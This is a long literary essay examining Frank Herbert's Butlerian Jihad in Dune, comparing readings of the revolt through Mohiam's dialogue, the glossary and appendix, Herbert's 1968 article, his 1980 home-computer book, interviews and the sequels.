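# What Frank Herbert meant by the Butlerian Jihad: machines as tools of human domination

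## What is the Butlerian Jihad, and what does Dune say about it?

The Butlerian Jihad is a war in the fictional past of Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), in which humans rose against their computers, "thinking machines" and robots, destroyed them, and forbade anyone to build them again. The war ended more than ten thousand years before the novel opens, and Herbert never told its story at length. *Dune* discusses it mainly in a conversation, a glossary entry and a few sentences in an appendix, and readers have drawn very different lessons from these passages.

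Some think the revolt was about people who used machines to control other people (the domination reading). Others think it was about human abilities and judgement weakening as people relied on machines (the dependence reading). In popular retellings, it is often a war against machines that had themselves enslaved humanity (the robot-war reading).

Frank Herbert (1920–1986) was an American journalist and science-fiction writer. *Dune* is set in the Imperium, a feudal empire of many worlds in which an emperor shares power with noble houses and a Spacing Guild monopolizes interstellar travel. Herbert's glossary sums up its rigid class system as "A place for every man and every man in his place." The hero is Paul Atreides, the fifteen-year-old son of a duke, whose family is about to take over the desert planet Arrakis, the only source of a drug on which the empire's whole economy depends.

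Herbert uses the revolt to explain why this society has starships but no computers. People do the work that machines once did. Mentats are people trained for "supreme accomplishments of logic", in the glossary's words, and they serve nobles as analysts and strategists. The Bene Gesserit, an order of women, train mind and body to an extraordinary degree and secretly manipulate politics and religion. Tim O'Reilly, in *Frank Herbert* (1981), called the revolt the "fundamental fact of history" in the Imperium, and it explains most of what is strange about that society.

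### The opening scene

Herbert introduces the revolt near the start of the novel. A week before the family leaves for Arrakis, Paul is visited by the Reverend Mother Gaius Helen Mohiam, a senior Bene Gesserit who serves the Emperor as a Truthsayer, someone who can tell when people are lying. She calls Paul to her chair using the Voice, a technique for controlling people through tone, and he obeys before he can think. When she orders him to put his right hand into a box, he starts to back away, but the Voice compels him and he slowly puts it in. She then holds a poisoned needle to his neck and tells him that the box will hurt and that she will kill him if he pulls his hand out.

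The test is meant to find out whether Paul is "human". Mohiam says an animal in a trap will chew off its own leg to escape, while a human would stay put, bear the pain and play dead in order to kill the trapper. "Human" here means someone who can master an impulse for the sake of a longer aim. It has little to do with species, and the Bene Gesserit do not think everyone qualifies. Paul feels as if his hand is burning to the bone, but he keeps it where it is and takes it out unmarked.

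After the test, Paul asks the Reverend Mother why she tests for humans. "To set you free," she answers. She explains that men once "turned their thinking over to machines" in the hope of becoming free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." Nearly every later argument about the revolt comes back to this remark.

Paul recognises the subject and quotes the Orange Catholic Bible, the holy book of the Imperium: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." Mohiam confirms that the verse goes back to the Butlerian Jihad, but she thinks it should have forbidden any machine made "to counterfeit a human mind". She asks whether Paul has studied the Mentat in his father's service, then tells him that the Great Revolt "took away a crutch". Human minds had to develop, and people founded schools to train them. Two of the chief schools survive, the Guild and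 the Bene Gesserit. The Bene Gesserit believe that the Guild concentrates on mathematics. Their own school has a different function, which Paul guesses is politics.

That is the whole exchange, about a dozen lines of dialogue.

### Mohiam's line

Mohiam says that men "turned their thinking over", which means they gave it up willingly. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has gathered the passages on the revolt in his *Dune notes*, emphasizes this verb: humankind "was not coerced" and gave its thinking away. Mohiam's remark is also specifically about thinking, so a people could leave its digging and hauling to machines without doing what she describes.

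In *Dune*, the Reverend Mother Gaius Helen Mohiam says that men once turned their thinking over to machines "in the hope that this would set them ...". She doesn't say what they wanted to be free from. It could have been the drudgery of calculation, the burden of making decisions, or the rule of other people, and Herbert gives no hint which. If they hoped to escape rulers, the outcome was bitter, because other men used machines to enslave them.

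In Mohiam's account, the "other men with machines" do the enslaving. The plain sense of "with" here is possession, as in "men with guns", though one could strain it to mean "alongside", so that people and machines ruled as partners. If machines had ruled in their own right, "other men" would be a very odd thing for her to say. Nothing in her remark supports the robot-war reading.

By Mohiam's account, handing over their thinking "permitted" people to be enslaved but was not slavery in itself. Once they had stopped thinking for themselves, they were exposed to whoever held the machines that now did it for them. Dependence therefore comes first and makes domination possible, so the two readings are less opposed in this sentence than their names suggest. After her exchange with Paul about scripture, Mohiam turns to dependence on its own, with the image of a crutch. Someone who leans on a crutch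 for long enough grows weak, and that weakness is a loss even if nobody exploits it.

She does not name the "other men" or say how they ruled. They might have used weapons, control of information, or advice that people had lost the ability to check. She blames people for the slavery, but she does not deny that some of the machines were conscious.

Mohiam also corrects the commandment's wording, replacing "likeness" with "counterfeit". "Likeness" is the word used in the biblical ban on graven images, and it forbids any resemblance. To "counterfeit" is to make a false thing that passes for the real one. Her version therefore seems to allow a machine that resembles a mind in some respects, so long as it does not stand in for one, and it suggests that a machine could only ever fake a mind. She also changes Paul's "man's mind" to "human mind", minutes after a test built on the idea that some people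 are not human. Herbert may have meant that as a joke at her expense, or he may have meant nothing by it. His glossary gives a third wording, with "likeness" and "a human mind". Such small variations look more like carelessness, or the way an old text changes over time, than a hidden message.

Mohiam is a biased witness. When she tells a future duke that machines lead to slavery and that her kind of schooling leads to freedom, she is partly promoting her own order, which owes its position to the revolt because its training is valuable in a world without computers. She also talks about freedom to a boy she has just threatened with death and forced to obey her by using the Voice. Her order keeps breeding records on the noble families and arranges matches to suit its own plans. According to the glossary, one of its branches is responsible for "sowing infectious superstitions on primitive worlds",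 which opens those worlds to exploitation.

Paul notices something of the sort. When she moves on to separating "human stock from animal stock" by breeding, he feels that she is sincere but that something is badly wrong. "You take a lot on yourselves," he tells her. He objects to the breeding, not to her history, and nothing in the scene suggests that her history is wrong. Arguably, a professional manipulator would even know how some people come to rule others. But her remark is a character's opinion, given for a purpose. Anyone who wants Herbert's own opinion has to look outside the fiction, above all to his journalism and his 1980 book on home computers.

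### The glossary and the appendix on religion

Herbert wrote the novel's appendices and glossary as documents from inside his invented world, with references to scholars who do not exist, so, like Mohiam's dialogue, they are not direct statements of his own views. They sound more detached than her dialogue, and their emphasis is different.

In the glossary of *Dune*, Herbert defines the Butlerian Jihad as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It lasted 93 years, from 201 to 108 B.G., and ended some 10,300 years before the main events of the novel. B.G. stands for "Before Guild", because the Imperium's calendar starts from the Guild's monopoly on space travel. The entry ends with the commandment.

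In this definition, Herbert lists only the kinds of machine that the crusaders attacked, and does not mention "other men" or slaves. The list includes "conscious robots", which is the best support in these pages for the robot-war reading, because a conscious robot could presumably have aims of its own. But Herbert does not write that any robot ruled or attacked anyone, and he is not consistent about what the machines were. Under "Bene Gesserit", in the same glossary, he refers to "the so-called 'thinking machines'", as if the name overstated what they could do. He also defines the word "jihad" by itself as a "fanatical crusade", which is an unflattering description of the rebellion.

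The appendix on religion focuses instead on what people in the Imperium believe and how they came to believe it. Herbert counts the Butlerian Jihad there among the "Ancient Teachings", alongside descendants of Islam, Buddhism and Judaism. Humanity had been travelling in space for eleven thousand years when the revolt came. He describes it as "two generations of chaos" in which "the god of machine-logic was overthrown among the masses" and a new principle took its place: "Man may not be replaced."

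A god is something people worship and obey, so the fault in this passage lies with the worshippers, who had made a mechanical way of reasoning their highest authority. The new principle is about replacement, which Mohiam never mentions. Branwen argues in *Dune notes* that the slogan would make no sense after a war with a murderous artificial intelligence, because a ban on autonomous machines would have dealt with that problem. This argument is fairly weak, because people who had just overthrown robot rulers might well swear that nothing would ever take humanity's place again. A better point against the robot-war reading is that Herbert describes killing by people and mentions none by machines. After the revolt, he writes, the leaders of religions "whose followers had spilled the blood of billions" began to meet and talk.

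The phrase "among the masses" is also curious. In the same appendix, Herbert describes the ruling class of the later Imperium as agnostics who treat religion as "a kind of puppet show" to keep the populace docile, and who believe that everything has a mechanical explanation. The two passages are within a couple of pages of each other, and together they could suggest that the god of machine-logic fell among ordinary people but survived among their rulers, though Herbert does not draw that conclusion himself.

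The meetings of religious leaders produced the Orange Catholic Bible after seven years of committee work and much rioting. Altered versions soon appeared that pandered to what Herbert calls "popular bigotry", so Mohiam's complaint that the book has the wrong words is plausible within the story. The book's highest law is "Thou shalt not disfigure the soul", the one commandment that the leaders found in all their faiths, rather than the ban on thinking machines. Herbert does not connect the two rules, although a reader who favours the dependence reading could easily do so.

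The passages do not give a single account of the Jihad. Mohiam speaks of enslavement by people and of a crutch. The glossary entry lists machines, with consciousness among their attributes, and the appendix is about false worship and the fear of replacement. These accounts are compatible, since a society could worship machine reasoning, grow feeble through relying on it and fall under the power of those who owned the machines. But in these passages, only one sentence of dialogue supports the domination reading. That sentence deserves weight because it is the only one that explains who did what to whom.

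In the next chapter, Baron Vladimir Harkonnen, the enemy of Paul's family, shows off his Mentat, Piter de Vries, to his nephew. He calls Piter "it", a trained thing with the drawback of being "encased in a human body", and muses that the ancients with their thinking machines "had the right idea". Stung, Piter snarls that the old machines "were toys compared to me" and that even the Baron could outperform them. Piter is vain and is talking about devices that vanished ten thousand years before he was born, so this is poor evidence of what they could do. Still, his description doesn't fit machines that could conquer a civilisation.

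The Baron's manners are more telling. The revolt took away the machines, but he uses a man as one and regrets only that the man has feelings. The Bene Gesserit are similar. In another appendix, Herbert describes the goal of their breeding programme as "a super-Mentat, a human computer". If Herbert saw the ban on thinking machines as a cure for domination, he depicted a world in which it had failed. The ban was also incomplete. The glossary lists the servok, a clockwork device for simple tasks that remained legal, and Richese, a planet that, along with Ix, escaped the worst of the revolt and still leads in "machine culture".

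### The name

Herbert does not explain the word "Butlerian" or mention anyone called Butler in the glossary or the appendix on religion. His son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson introduced a Butler much later, in *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), where the grief of a woman named Serena Butler sets off the war.

The usual explanation is that the name refers to the English novelist Samuel Butler (1835–1902). In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to *The Press*, a newspaper in New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving too, and that humans were speeding the process by giving them ever more power to regulate themselves. In time this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humanity, and people would become "the inferior race". Butler already saw men "bound down as slaves to tend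 them". He called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He returned to the theme in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that has done away with its advanced machinery for fear of what it might become.

Samuel Butler called for war on the machines, so he is an obvious source for Herbert's Butlerian Jihad, and many writers take the link for granted. The essay *On the Origins of Dune's Butlerian Jihad* presents him as the man "that inspired it all". Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, calls the name a homage to Butler's *Erewhon* but offers no evidence. Other sources are more careful. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* says Butler's 1863 letter is "thought to have inspired" Herbert, and the journal article *A Butlerian Hauntology* traces a "possible genealogy" to "The Book of the Machines", a part of *Erewhon*.

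Branwen denies that Herbert named the revolt after Samuel Butler. Branwen's essay *Dune genetics* makes the milder claim that the name "accidentally" ended up referring to both Samuel Butler and a friend of Herbert's who was an activist against development. On that account, Herbert presumably had the friend in mind, and the reference to the Victorian novelist is a coincidence.

Knowing where the name came from would reveal little about what Herbert meant by the Jihad. Samuel Butler feared that machines would become a rival species and hold "the real supremacy over the world", while Mohiam blames men. So even if Herbert took the name from "Darwin among the Machines" or *Erewhon*, that would not show that he shared Butler's fear. Naming the Jihad after a friend who fought developers would fit the domination reading better, since that fight was between people, but a private joke in a name is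 weak support for any theory of what a novel means. The origin of the name remains an open question. The case for Samuel Butler rests on a resemblance that could be homage or coincidence, and only a statement from Herbert about why he chose the word could settle it.

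## Did Herbert fear computers, or the people who control them?

In 1968, three years after *Dune* came out, Herbert wrote an article for the *San Francisco Examiner* that imagined another revolt against computers, this time on Earth. The article pretended to look back from 2068. The history books of that year, he wrote, would describe violence at the turn of the century, "when people revolted against computer control". Someone had used stored data "to harass and persecute" people whose views differed from the majority's. The rebels destroyed most of the computers and erased what was on them.

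The computers in this story only store information, although the phrase "computer control" could suggest that they were in charge. Herbert doesn't say who did the persecuting, but it must have been people. To that extent the article matches Mohiam's line about "other men with machines". Unlike in her account, however, nobody in the article has handed over their thinking, and the victims are the people who still think for themselves. Their persecutors also seem to be the majority, or a government acting for it, whereas Mohiam's "other men" sound more like a small ruling group. The article therefore fits the domination reading but provides little support for the dependence reading.

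### The National Data Center

Herbert wrote that the data in his story had grown out of "the old National Data Center", a name many of his readers would have recognised. In the mid-1960s, economists and officials proposed that the US government pool the records its agencies kept separately, so that researchers could study them together. A House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher, a Democrat from New Jersey, held hearings in 1966 on how this would affect people's privacy. The government never built the center.

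Arthur Miller (1967), a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued against the proposed data center in *The National Data Center and Personal Privacy*, published in *The Atlantic*. He feared that a central computer might become "the heart of a government surveillance system" (reprinted in Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database*, 2008). He pointed out that officials could add credit ratings, school records and medical files from outside the federal government, and so obtain information they had no authority to collect themselves. Gizmodo Australia quotes his example of a false entry, "associates with known criminals". The man it described could do nothing about it and probably wouldn't know it existed.

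Alan Westin made a more lurid prediction in *Playboy* in 1968, that "a record-control society" would arrive within seven years, according to io9's *In Dystopian 1975, The Government's "Snooping Machine" Watches Us All*. He described a camera at a tollgate reading a commuter's license plate and a computer checking it against lists of wanted persons and stolen cars.

Herbert's article was therefore a dramatic version of a common worry in 1968. It is good evidence of how he thought about computers that year, but weaker evidence of what he meant when he wrote *Dune*. O'Reilly dates the writing of the novel to 1963, before the Data Center was a public controversy, so the proposal can't have inspired Mohiam's line. O'Reilly acknowledges the gap, and says only that the idea for the Jihad "may have come" from the fear of computers in Herbert's own society. The notes to O'Reilly's book cite his own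 interviews with Herbert in 1978 and 1979, so he could have asked. If Herbert had told him where the idea came from, O'Reilly would presumably have quoted the answer instead of guessing.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, described this fear before the Data Center, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He was responding to a Dominican friar, Dominique Dubarle, who had imagined a machine that could govern whole societies by calculating how people would behave. Wiener feared that a person or a group would use such a machine to increase their control over everyone else. He did not expect the machine itself to seize power, because he thought it helpless on its own. He also feared that leaders would rule without a machine, by methods as indifferent to human beings as if a machine had devised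 them.

The first of these fears is very close to Mohiam's line. The second would suit the Imperium, where a baron can treat his human Mentat as a piece of equipment. But these resemblances don't show that Herbert had read Wiener. O'Reilly names a different influence, the general semantics of Alfred Korzybski, a theory of how people come to confuse words with the things they stand for. Herbert studied it in San Francisco around the time he was writing *Dune*. Still, Wiener had published the idea of people ruling others through computers well before Herbert gave it to Mohiam.

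### What he told interviewers

Herbert returned to the subject of power in *Frank Herbert 1969 Willis E. McNelly DUNE Tape Interview* (McNelly, 1969), recorded at his home in Fairfax, California, in February 1969. Willis McNelly taught English at a California university and had put *Dune* on his science-fiction course. When McNelly mentioned the rival forces on Arrakis, Herbert answered that "the name of the game is power", as it was in the present day. He gave the same answer when McNelly asked why the Bene Gesserit wanted the superhuman they were trying to breed. Herbert explained that they stay in the background and want a user of power whom they can control.

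He also talked about "Western man", who assumes that enough force will solve any problem and that enough data will let him subdue nature. In Herbert's original plan for the novel, Kynes, the ecologist of Arrakis, stood for this attitude. Kynes dies in the desert, understanding exactly what is killing him but unable to stop it. Herbert thought people needed "a science of wisdom" instead. He was criticizing faith in data, which is close to the "god of machine-logic" in *Dune*'s appendix, but he was discussing deserts and ecology, and it would be a stretch to treat the remark as a comment on computers.

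When interviewers asked where *Dune* came from, Herbert started with subjects other than the Jihad. He told McNelly about an article he had planned on controlling sand dunes in Oregon. He told *Vertex* (1973), a science-fiction magazine, that he had long wanted to write about "the messianic impulse in human society". The Jihad may therefore have begun as a practical device, since a novelist who wants sword fights and human calculators in the far future has to get rid of the computers. That wouldn't make Mohiam's explanation insincere, but it is a reason not to treat the revolt as the message Herbert built the book around.

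Herbert does not explain the Jihad in any of these remarks. In a recollection that *Dune notes* reproduces, McNelly said that he and Herbert had planned, near the end of Herbert's life, to write a prequel about it together, and that Herbert had agreed to McNelly's general plot outline. Herbert died before they could finish it, and McNelly had no written notes from him about it.

### A home computer guide with a political argument

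Herbert set out his views on computers at much greater length in a how-to book, *Without Me You're Nothing*. Herbert and Barnard (1980) promised to teach complete beginners to choose, understand and program their own computer. *Without Me You're Nothing* (2018), an article about the book, describes Max Barnard as a computer professional who had designed Herbert's home system. The book's title comes from its advice that, before first using a new computer, the owner should stand in front of it and say, "You stupid, inanimate chunk of hardware! Without me, you're nothing!"

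Herbert and Barnard begin their political argument on the first page of the first chapter, telling readers they have been lied to about computers as part of a partly unconscious conspiracy to keep the machines "in the hands of an elite few". The sentence most like Mohiam's comes a page later and is about the United States in 1980: "You are already being taken advantage of by people with computers."

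They write that business and government had used computers to violate people's privacy, and that private information from data banks was on sale to people who used it to plan "assaults on your wallet and on your liberties". On a smaller scale, they accuse big companies of sending monthly bills just before posting the customer's last payment. Each overcharge was small, but together they gave the company a large interest-free loan. They promise that a home computer would expose the trick in ten seconds.

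They are just as hard on the phrase "computer error". In their view, people make errors, write bad programs and build hardware that breaks, so anyone who blames the computer is avoiding responsibility, and the reader should call that person a liar. They write that the excuse leads to "a kind of mental parasitism, a destructive dependency". It also shows how someone could dominate others through a machine without using force. A clerk can end an argument by blaming the computer if the customer believes that computers act on their own.

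### The "computer intelligence" scare

Herbert and Barnard dismiss the fear that computers will rebel. They complain of people "blathering about their fears of 'computer intelligence'" and claiming that machine intelligence will one day win out over human intelligence. "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen," they write. They think this fear is probably the biggest obstacle to the useful spread of personal computers.

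Herbert and Barnard's technical argument is crude. They write that a switch in a computer has two connections, while the equivalent branches in the brain can have as many as 300,000, and that nobody has shown that the brain works by mechanical rules. They say a computer has no will, consciousness or desires, and no emotion to make it act on its own. They also object to calling a computer's storage "memory", because the human word encourages the illusion that the machine has a mind, an objection Korzybski would have shared. Computers have since done a good deal that Herbert and Barnard ruled out, including creative work, but the passage is still reliable evidence of what Herbert believed.

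This passage counts against the robot-war reading, though less decisively than it might seem. Novelists write about things they don't believe in, and *Dune*'s glossary does mention "conscious robots", which Herbert in 1980 apparently thought impossible. He could have put a robot uprising into his invented history because it made good drama. But the passage does rule out that he meant such an uprising as a serious prediction, so if the Jihad was a warning about the real world, it must have been about something else.

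### Tools, beliefs and power structures

The most revealing chapter is titled "The Logical Crutch", which recalls Mohiam's remark that the Great Revolt "took away a crutch". Herbert and Barnard's crutch is logic, which they think is the only kind of reasoning a computer can do. They write that people have come to treat logic as "a Delphic oracle that cannot fail" and trust computers for the same reason. They consider logic a good tool within its limits, but warn that "overdependence upon logic can weaken our abilities", including the sudden insights that they believe lead to many scientific discoveries.

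They then turn to politics, writing that technology was already destroying people and that those responsible were telling more and more lies to cover up its failures. They mention Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that had a partial meltdown in 1979. Yet they argue that "it is not our tools that are at fault", but how people use them and "the beliefs we invest in them". Those beliefs matter as much to the argument as the misuse does, because a person who thinks a computer is an oracle will accept whatever comes out of it, and so will obey whoever decides what goes in.

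Herbert and Barnard question people's dependence on "limited and limiting systems", by which they mean schemes of fixed rules that people mistake for a complete account of the world. They also question "the power structures that have grown up around such systems", and the multinational monopolies that "deepen our dependence and usurp the functions of representative government". In Mohiam's account, people first become dependent and are then enslaved. In 1980 Herbert adds that the people who profit from dependence work to increase it. He and Barnard accuse the computer industry, for example, of making its machines difficult on purpose so that customers would keep needing experts.

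Their remedy was for everyone to own a computer and understand it. They call the personal computer "potentially the most powerful instrument of individual freedom ever conceived". A network of them, spread widely through a free society and used openly and wisely, would be "a bulwark against all attempts at enslavement". Citizens could check politicians' voting records and search large stores of information for themselves. Wide use of home computers would therefore threaten "any power structure based on deception or concealment".

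The remedy of giving more people computers is less convincing than the diagnosis. A home computer might help someone catch a dishonest bill, but it would not stop a government from keeping files on dissenters, the danger Herbert described in his 1968 article. Herbert and Barnard preferred spreading the machines to leaving them with a few people, but they knew that wider access had its own risks. In an appendix, they worry that someone in a small country might use computers to produce a plague, or that a "military genius" might think he had found the key to world conquest.

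The book is imperfect evidence of Herbert's own views. He and Barnard wanted people to buy computers, and they had applied for a patent on the programming system and keyboard the book describes. They also wrote as "we", so it's impossible to tell which sentences are Herbert's and which are Barnard's. But they could have promoted computers without attacking monopolies or claiming that without home computers "the Bill of Rights is dead". Herbert had also blamed people in 1968, when he had no computer book to sell.

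### Why promote what the Jihad destroyed?

Herbert urged everyone to buy a computer, and he doesn't seem to have been embarrassed about having invented a holy war against them. In a chapter on writing, he and Barnard cite *Dune* as a book that a computer would have made easier to write, because it could have organised the mountains of notes and done the calculations in minutes.

Herbert never recommended the Jihad, which is bloody and fanatical in the novel. In 1980 he and Barnard wrote, "Any attempt to ban them will only drive computers underground." They expected people in power to try to restrict home computers to protect themselves. The Imperium's ban works rather like that, since it shields the Guild and the Bene Gesserit from competition.

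Computers had also changed by 1980. In 1968 a computer was a very expensive machine that belonged to an institution, and ordinary people were more likely to appear in its files than to use it. Buying their own was hardly a realistic way to break the institution's power over them. By Herbert and Barnard's account, the Altair kit went on sale in 1974 for $420, while competing manufacturers still thought of a cheap computer as one that cost $100,000. If the trouble is that only a few people have computers, one solution is to smash the machines, as the rebels in the *Examiner* article did, and another is to distribute them widely, which had become possible by 1980.

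Both as a novelist and as a computer enthusiast, Herbert blamed people and had little fear of the machines themselves. He feared what people would do with computers, and what others would let those people get away with if they thought a computer could not be wrong.

The two positions agree less about dependence. Mohiam believes that human minds developed because the revolt took the machines away. Herbert and Barnard argue that computers are "challenging us to use more of our abilities", so they see using the machine as the training. In their appendix on what they call the biomachine, they go further and predict that people will one day have a pea-sized computer implanted in their bodies and linked directly to their thoughts. "We will become increasingly dependent upon computers and they upon us," they write, and they describe the link as "a kind of ultimate prosthesis". They expect "severe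 times" when it arrives, but they don't propose to prevent it. Mohiam would probably reject such a prosthesis as another crutch.

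## What did Herbert think reliance on machines and leaders does to people?

Characters in Herbert's five sequels to *Dune* sometimes look back on the Butlerian Jihad. Branwen's *Dune notes* collects many of these passages. The speakers in the collected passages are more concerned with what thinking machines did to the people who used them, and none repeats Mohiam's charge that "other men with machines" enslaved humanity.

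### Machines and habits

The sequel *Children of Dune* (1976) has a scene from the revolt. Paul's son, Leto II, has inherited his ancestors' memories, and in a vision he finds himself among the rebels, listening to a preacher. "Humans must set their own guidelines," the preacher says, because machines cannot do it for them. He calls the Jihad a "dump program" for getting rid of "the things which destroy us as humans".

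Branwen thinks the sermon would be strange if the machines were trying to exterminate everyone. He points out that nobody in a zombie film rallies the survivors by telling them that zombies can't set their guidelines. This is a good argument against the robot-war reading. The sermon fits the dependence reading much better, because the preacher complains that people have let machines decide how they should live.

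The preacher doesn't mention anyone who profited from this. But he also says that reasoning depends on programming, and if so, whoever programs a machine that sets the guidelines sets them for everyone else. Herbert leaves the reader to draw that conclusion. He may also have meant the scene to be ironic, since the preacher is telling a congregation what to think and describing a holy war in computer jargon.

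In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto II, who has ruled the empire for 3,500 years, says "The target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude as much as the machines." Humans "had set those machines to usurp our sense of beauty" and the "selfdom" from which people make "living judgments". Leto doesn't say whether the humans who did this also lost their own judgement, so he could mean that people weakened themselves or that a few weakened the rest.

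He doesn't define the machine-attitude either, but another remark in the novel helps to explain it. Drawing a lesson from "past over-machined societies", he tells Marcus Claire Luyseyal, a Bene Gesserit envoy, that devices "condition the users to employ each other the way they employ machines" (as worded on the quotation website Quotewise). This remark links dependence to domination more closely than any other in the sequels. Someone who spends all day giving orders to obedient equipment may come to expect obedience from people too.

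Leto makes a related point to Siona, a young rebel he is testing in the desert. He tells her that machines "increase the number of things we can do without thinking", and that those things are "the real danger". His example is the face mask of her desert suit. She has been losing water because she forgot to use it. When she complains that he could have warned her, he replies that a warning would have increased her dependency, which suggests that a helpful guide can do the same harm as a helpful machine.

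The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had taken the opposite view in 1911, writing that civilization advances by extending the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Leto's line reads almost like a reply, though Herbert may not have intended one. Whitehead has a point, because nobody could get through a day thinking about everything. Leto's warning makes most sense if it applies to the "living judgments" he mentions elsewhere, not to every chore a machine takes over.

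People can also keep the machine-attitude without machines. In another passage in Branwen's collection, Herbert describes an official whose "gods were Routine and Records". The man pays lip service to the Butlerian ban and employs Mentats instead of computers, but he misses the ban's purpose because he prefers "machines to men, statistics to individuals".

Alia, Paul's sister and the regent in *Children of Dune*, goes further. She has begun to distrust her husband, the Mentat Duncan Idaho, and longs for "a compliant machine", because "You could never distrust a machine." Branwen argues that she could not think this if she remembered machines enslaving humanity, and she does have ancestral memories that should reach back to the revolt. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because Alia is losing her mind in this novel. The personality of her ancestor Baron Harkonnen is taking her over,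 and in *Dune* the Baron thought the ancients had had the right idea.

A line in *Dune Messiah* (1969) could support the robot-war reading. Alia practises fencing against a mechanical opponent, and Herbert writes, "Once, they'd been guided by an artificial intelligence, computer brains." Branwen takes "they" to mean humanity and stresses that "guided" is a mild word for what a murderous machine would do. But "they" could just as well mean the fencing machines, in which case the line only describes how they used to work. Herbert adds that such things still have an "aura of aristocratic vice", which at least suggests that people associated them with the upper class.

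Leto has ancestral memories of the Jihad, so he ought to know what it was about, but his opinions can't simply be taken as Herbert's. He is a tyrant who warns people about dependence while making the whole empire depend on him. By his own account he does this deliberately, so that humanity will never again submit to anyone like him. In a mid-1980s interview, excerpted in The Augustry's online collection *Frank Herbert and Proto-Complexity*, Herbert said he had wanted to see what would become of a society "under the thumb of one individual for 3,500 years", and he compared the novel to *1984*. Still, Leto's opinions are close to what Herbert and Barnard had written about computers a year before the novel.

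### The ship that wanted worship

Herbert wrote at greater length about reliance on a machine in *Destination: Void* (1966), a non-*Dune* novel that O'Reilly describes in detail. A starship is carrying three thousand frozen colonists to a planet of the star Tau Ceti. The living human brain that ran the ship has gone insane, and so have its two replacements. The four waking crew members must either slow the ship, so that the journey takes generations, or build a conscious computer to run it.

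The mission's planners have deceived the crew. Tau Ceti has no habitable planet, and they designed the ship to break down so that fear of death would force the crew to create an artificial mind. The planners have also conditioned the engineer, Bickel, so that he cannot consider turning back, and given the chaplain, Flattery, a hidden switch to destroy the ship if the new mind seems too dangerous.

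Bickel connects himself to the computer and transfers the pattern of his mind to it. Flattery decides that they have gone too far and uses his switch, but the threat of death finally makes the computer conscious. It carries the ship to Tau Ceti almost instantly and turns a barren planet there into a paradise. Then it tells the crew, "You must decide how you will worship Me."

O'Reilly reads the computer as an embodiment of the human wish for a saviour. During the voyage, Bickel realises that the crew's troubles began when they lost the minds that had been shielding them from the unknown. He wants a protector, and when he copies his mind into the computer, he copies that wish too. O'Reilly is not surprised that a machine "born to protect them now desires to rule them". He sees the same psychology in the Fremen, the desert people of Arrakis, who make Paul their messiah. He treats faith in technology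 and faith in messiahs as a search for a substitute father.

According to The Augustry, Herbert said in a 1985 speech that the novel explored an unconscious belief that all would be well with the universe if only people had "invented the right machine". He had similarly told McNelly in 1969 that the basic fallacy in science was the idea that people can invent anything they imagine and, "having invented it, we must use it".

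Still, the computer in *Destination: Void* has a will and enormous power of its own. Herbert published the novel only a year after *Dune*, so he could imagine a machine that ruled people, even if he and Barnard later dismissed the idea as science-fiction drama. But the computer doesn't conquer anyone. The crew build it because they want something to look after them, and they are under pressure from people who have manipulated them all along.

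The crew also grow more capable while they have no machine to protect them. One by one, they reach a heightened awareness in which they could run the ship by hand, much as Mohiam says human minds developed after the revolt took away their "crutch". But Herbert doesn't conclude that they shouldn't have built the computer, and O'Reilly notes that he never takes a position on whether they should have slowed down or pressed on.

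### Superheroes and their followers

Herbert's most direct statement about handing over judgement concerns leaders. In the notes to *Dune The Banquet Scene*, a recording of him reading from the novel, Herbert (1977) wrote that *Dune* began with a theory that "superheroes were disastrous for humans". He argued that even if a hero never made a mistake, people who did would take over whatever he had started. He could think of no better way to destroy a civilization than to have people "turning over their judgement and decision-making faculties to a superhero".

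In *Dune*, Mohiam says that men "turned their thinking over to machines". The two sentences are so alike that they seem to express a single idea. People hand their judgement to a machine in one and to a hero in the other. As far as the surviving interviews show, Herbert never pointed out the connection. He also wrote the notes twelve years after the novel came out, and admitted in them that time has "a way of refining the original intent". But he had already told McNelly in 1969 that one thread of *Dune* was about how a society creates a messiah.

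Herbert thought followers shared the blame with their leaders. In the notes he warns readers not to be taken in by Paul's family, who are admirable but treat "common folk" as arrogantly as their enemies do. Both sides use their supporters and take care to keep them as followers. "The arrogant are, in part, created by the meek," he writes, and he tells readers he is showing them their "own participation" in the process. This resembles Mohiam's account, in which people give up their thinking before anyone enslaves them.

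Herbert's view of feudalism is similar. O'Reilly, citing the McNelly interview, says Herbert contends that people naturally fall into feudalism, with some leading and others "surrendering the responsibility to make their own decisions". In the transcript, Herbert calls feudalism "a natural condition of human beings", though not the only one or the right one. He doesn't mention surrendering responsibility, but one page of the transcript is missing, so he may have said it there. If not, the phrase is O'Reilly's, and a fair summary of what Herbert wrote in 1977.

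Herbert illustrated what he meant by "natural" by telling McNelly about beavers in a Berlin museum. They had lived in cages for about seventy generations when a bomb freed them during the Second World War, and they immediately built dams. Herbert thought people return to tribes and lords just as readily, and he gave hippies and business companies as examples. The story proves little, because nobody has shown that people inherit feudalism the way beavers inherit dam-building.

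In the 1980s Herbert usually explained the danger in terms of power. In a 1984 interview reprinted by Futures Past Editions (2013), he said that even a perfectly good hero creates a power structure just by existing, and that this structure attracts corruptible people as a magnet attracts iron filings. He made the same argument in The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Waldenbooks Tape Interview (with David Lynch)*, recorded around the release of Lynch's film of *Dune*. There he gave the example of the Soviet Union, whose revolutionaries had "real evils to address" but ended up with a bureaucracy he considered almost an exact copy of the Czarist regime. He added that a leader's mistakes are "amplified by the number who follow without question".

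### The warning label

Herbert's best-known remark about leaders is that charismatic ones "ought to come with a warning label on their forehead" reading "May be dangerous to your health". Quotewise prints a long version, without giving a source, in which Herbert says this idea is why he wrote the *Dune* series. He then calls John Kennedy one of the most dangerous presidents of the century, because people didn't question him, and Richard Nixon probably the most valuable, because he taught Americans to distrust government.

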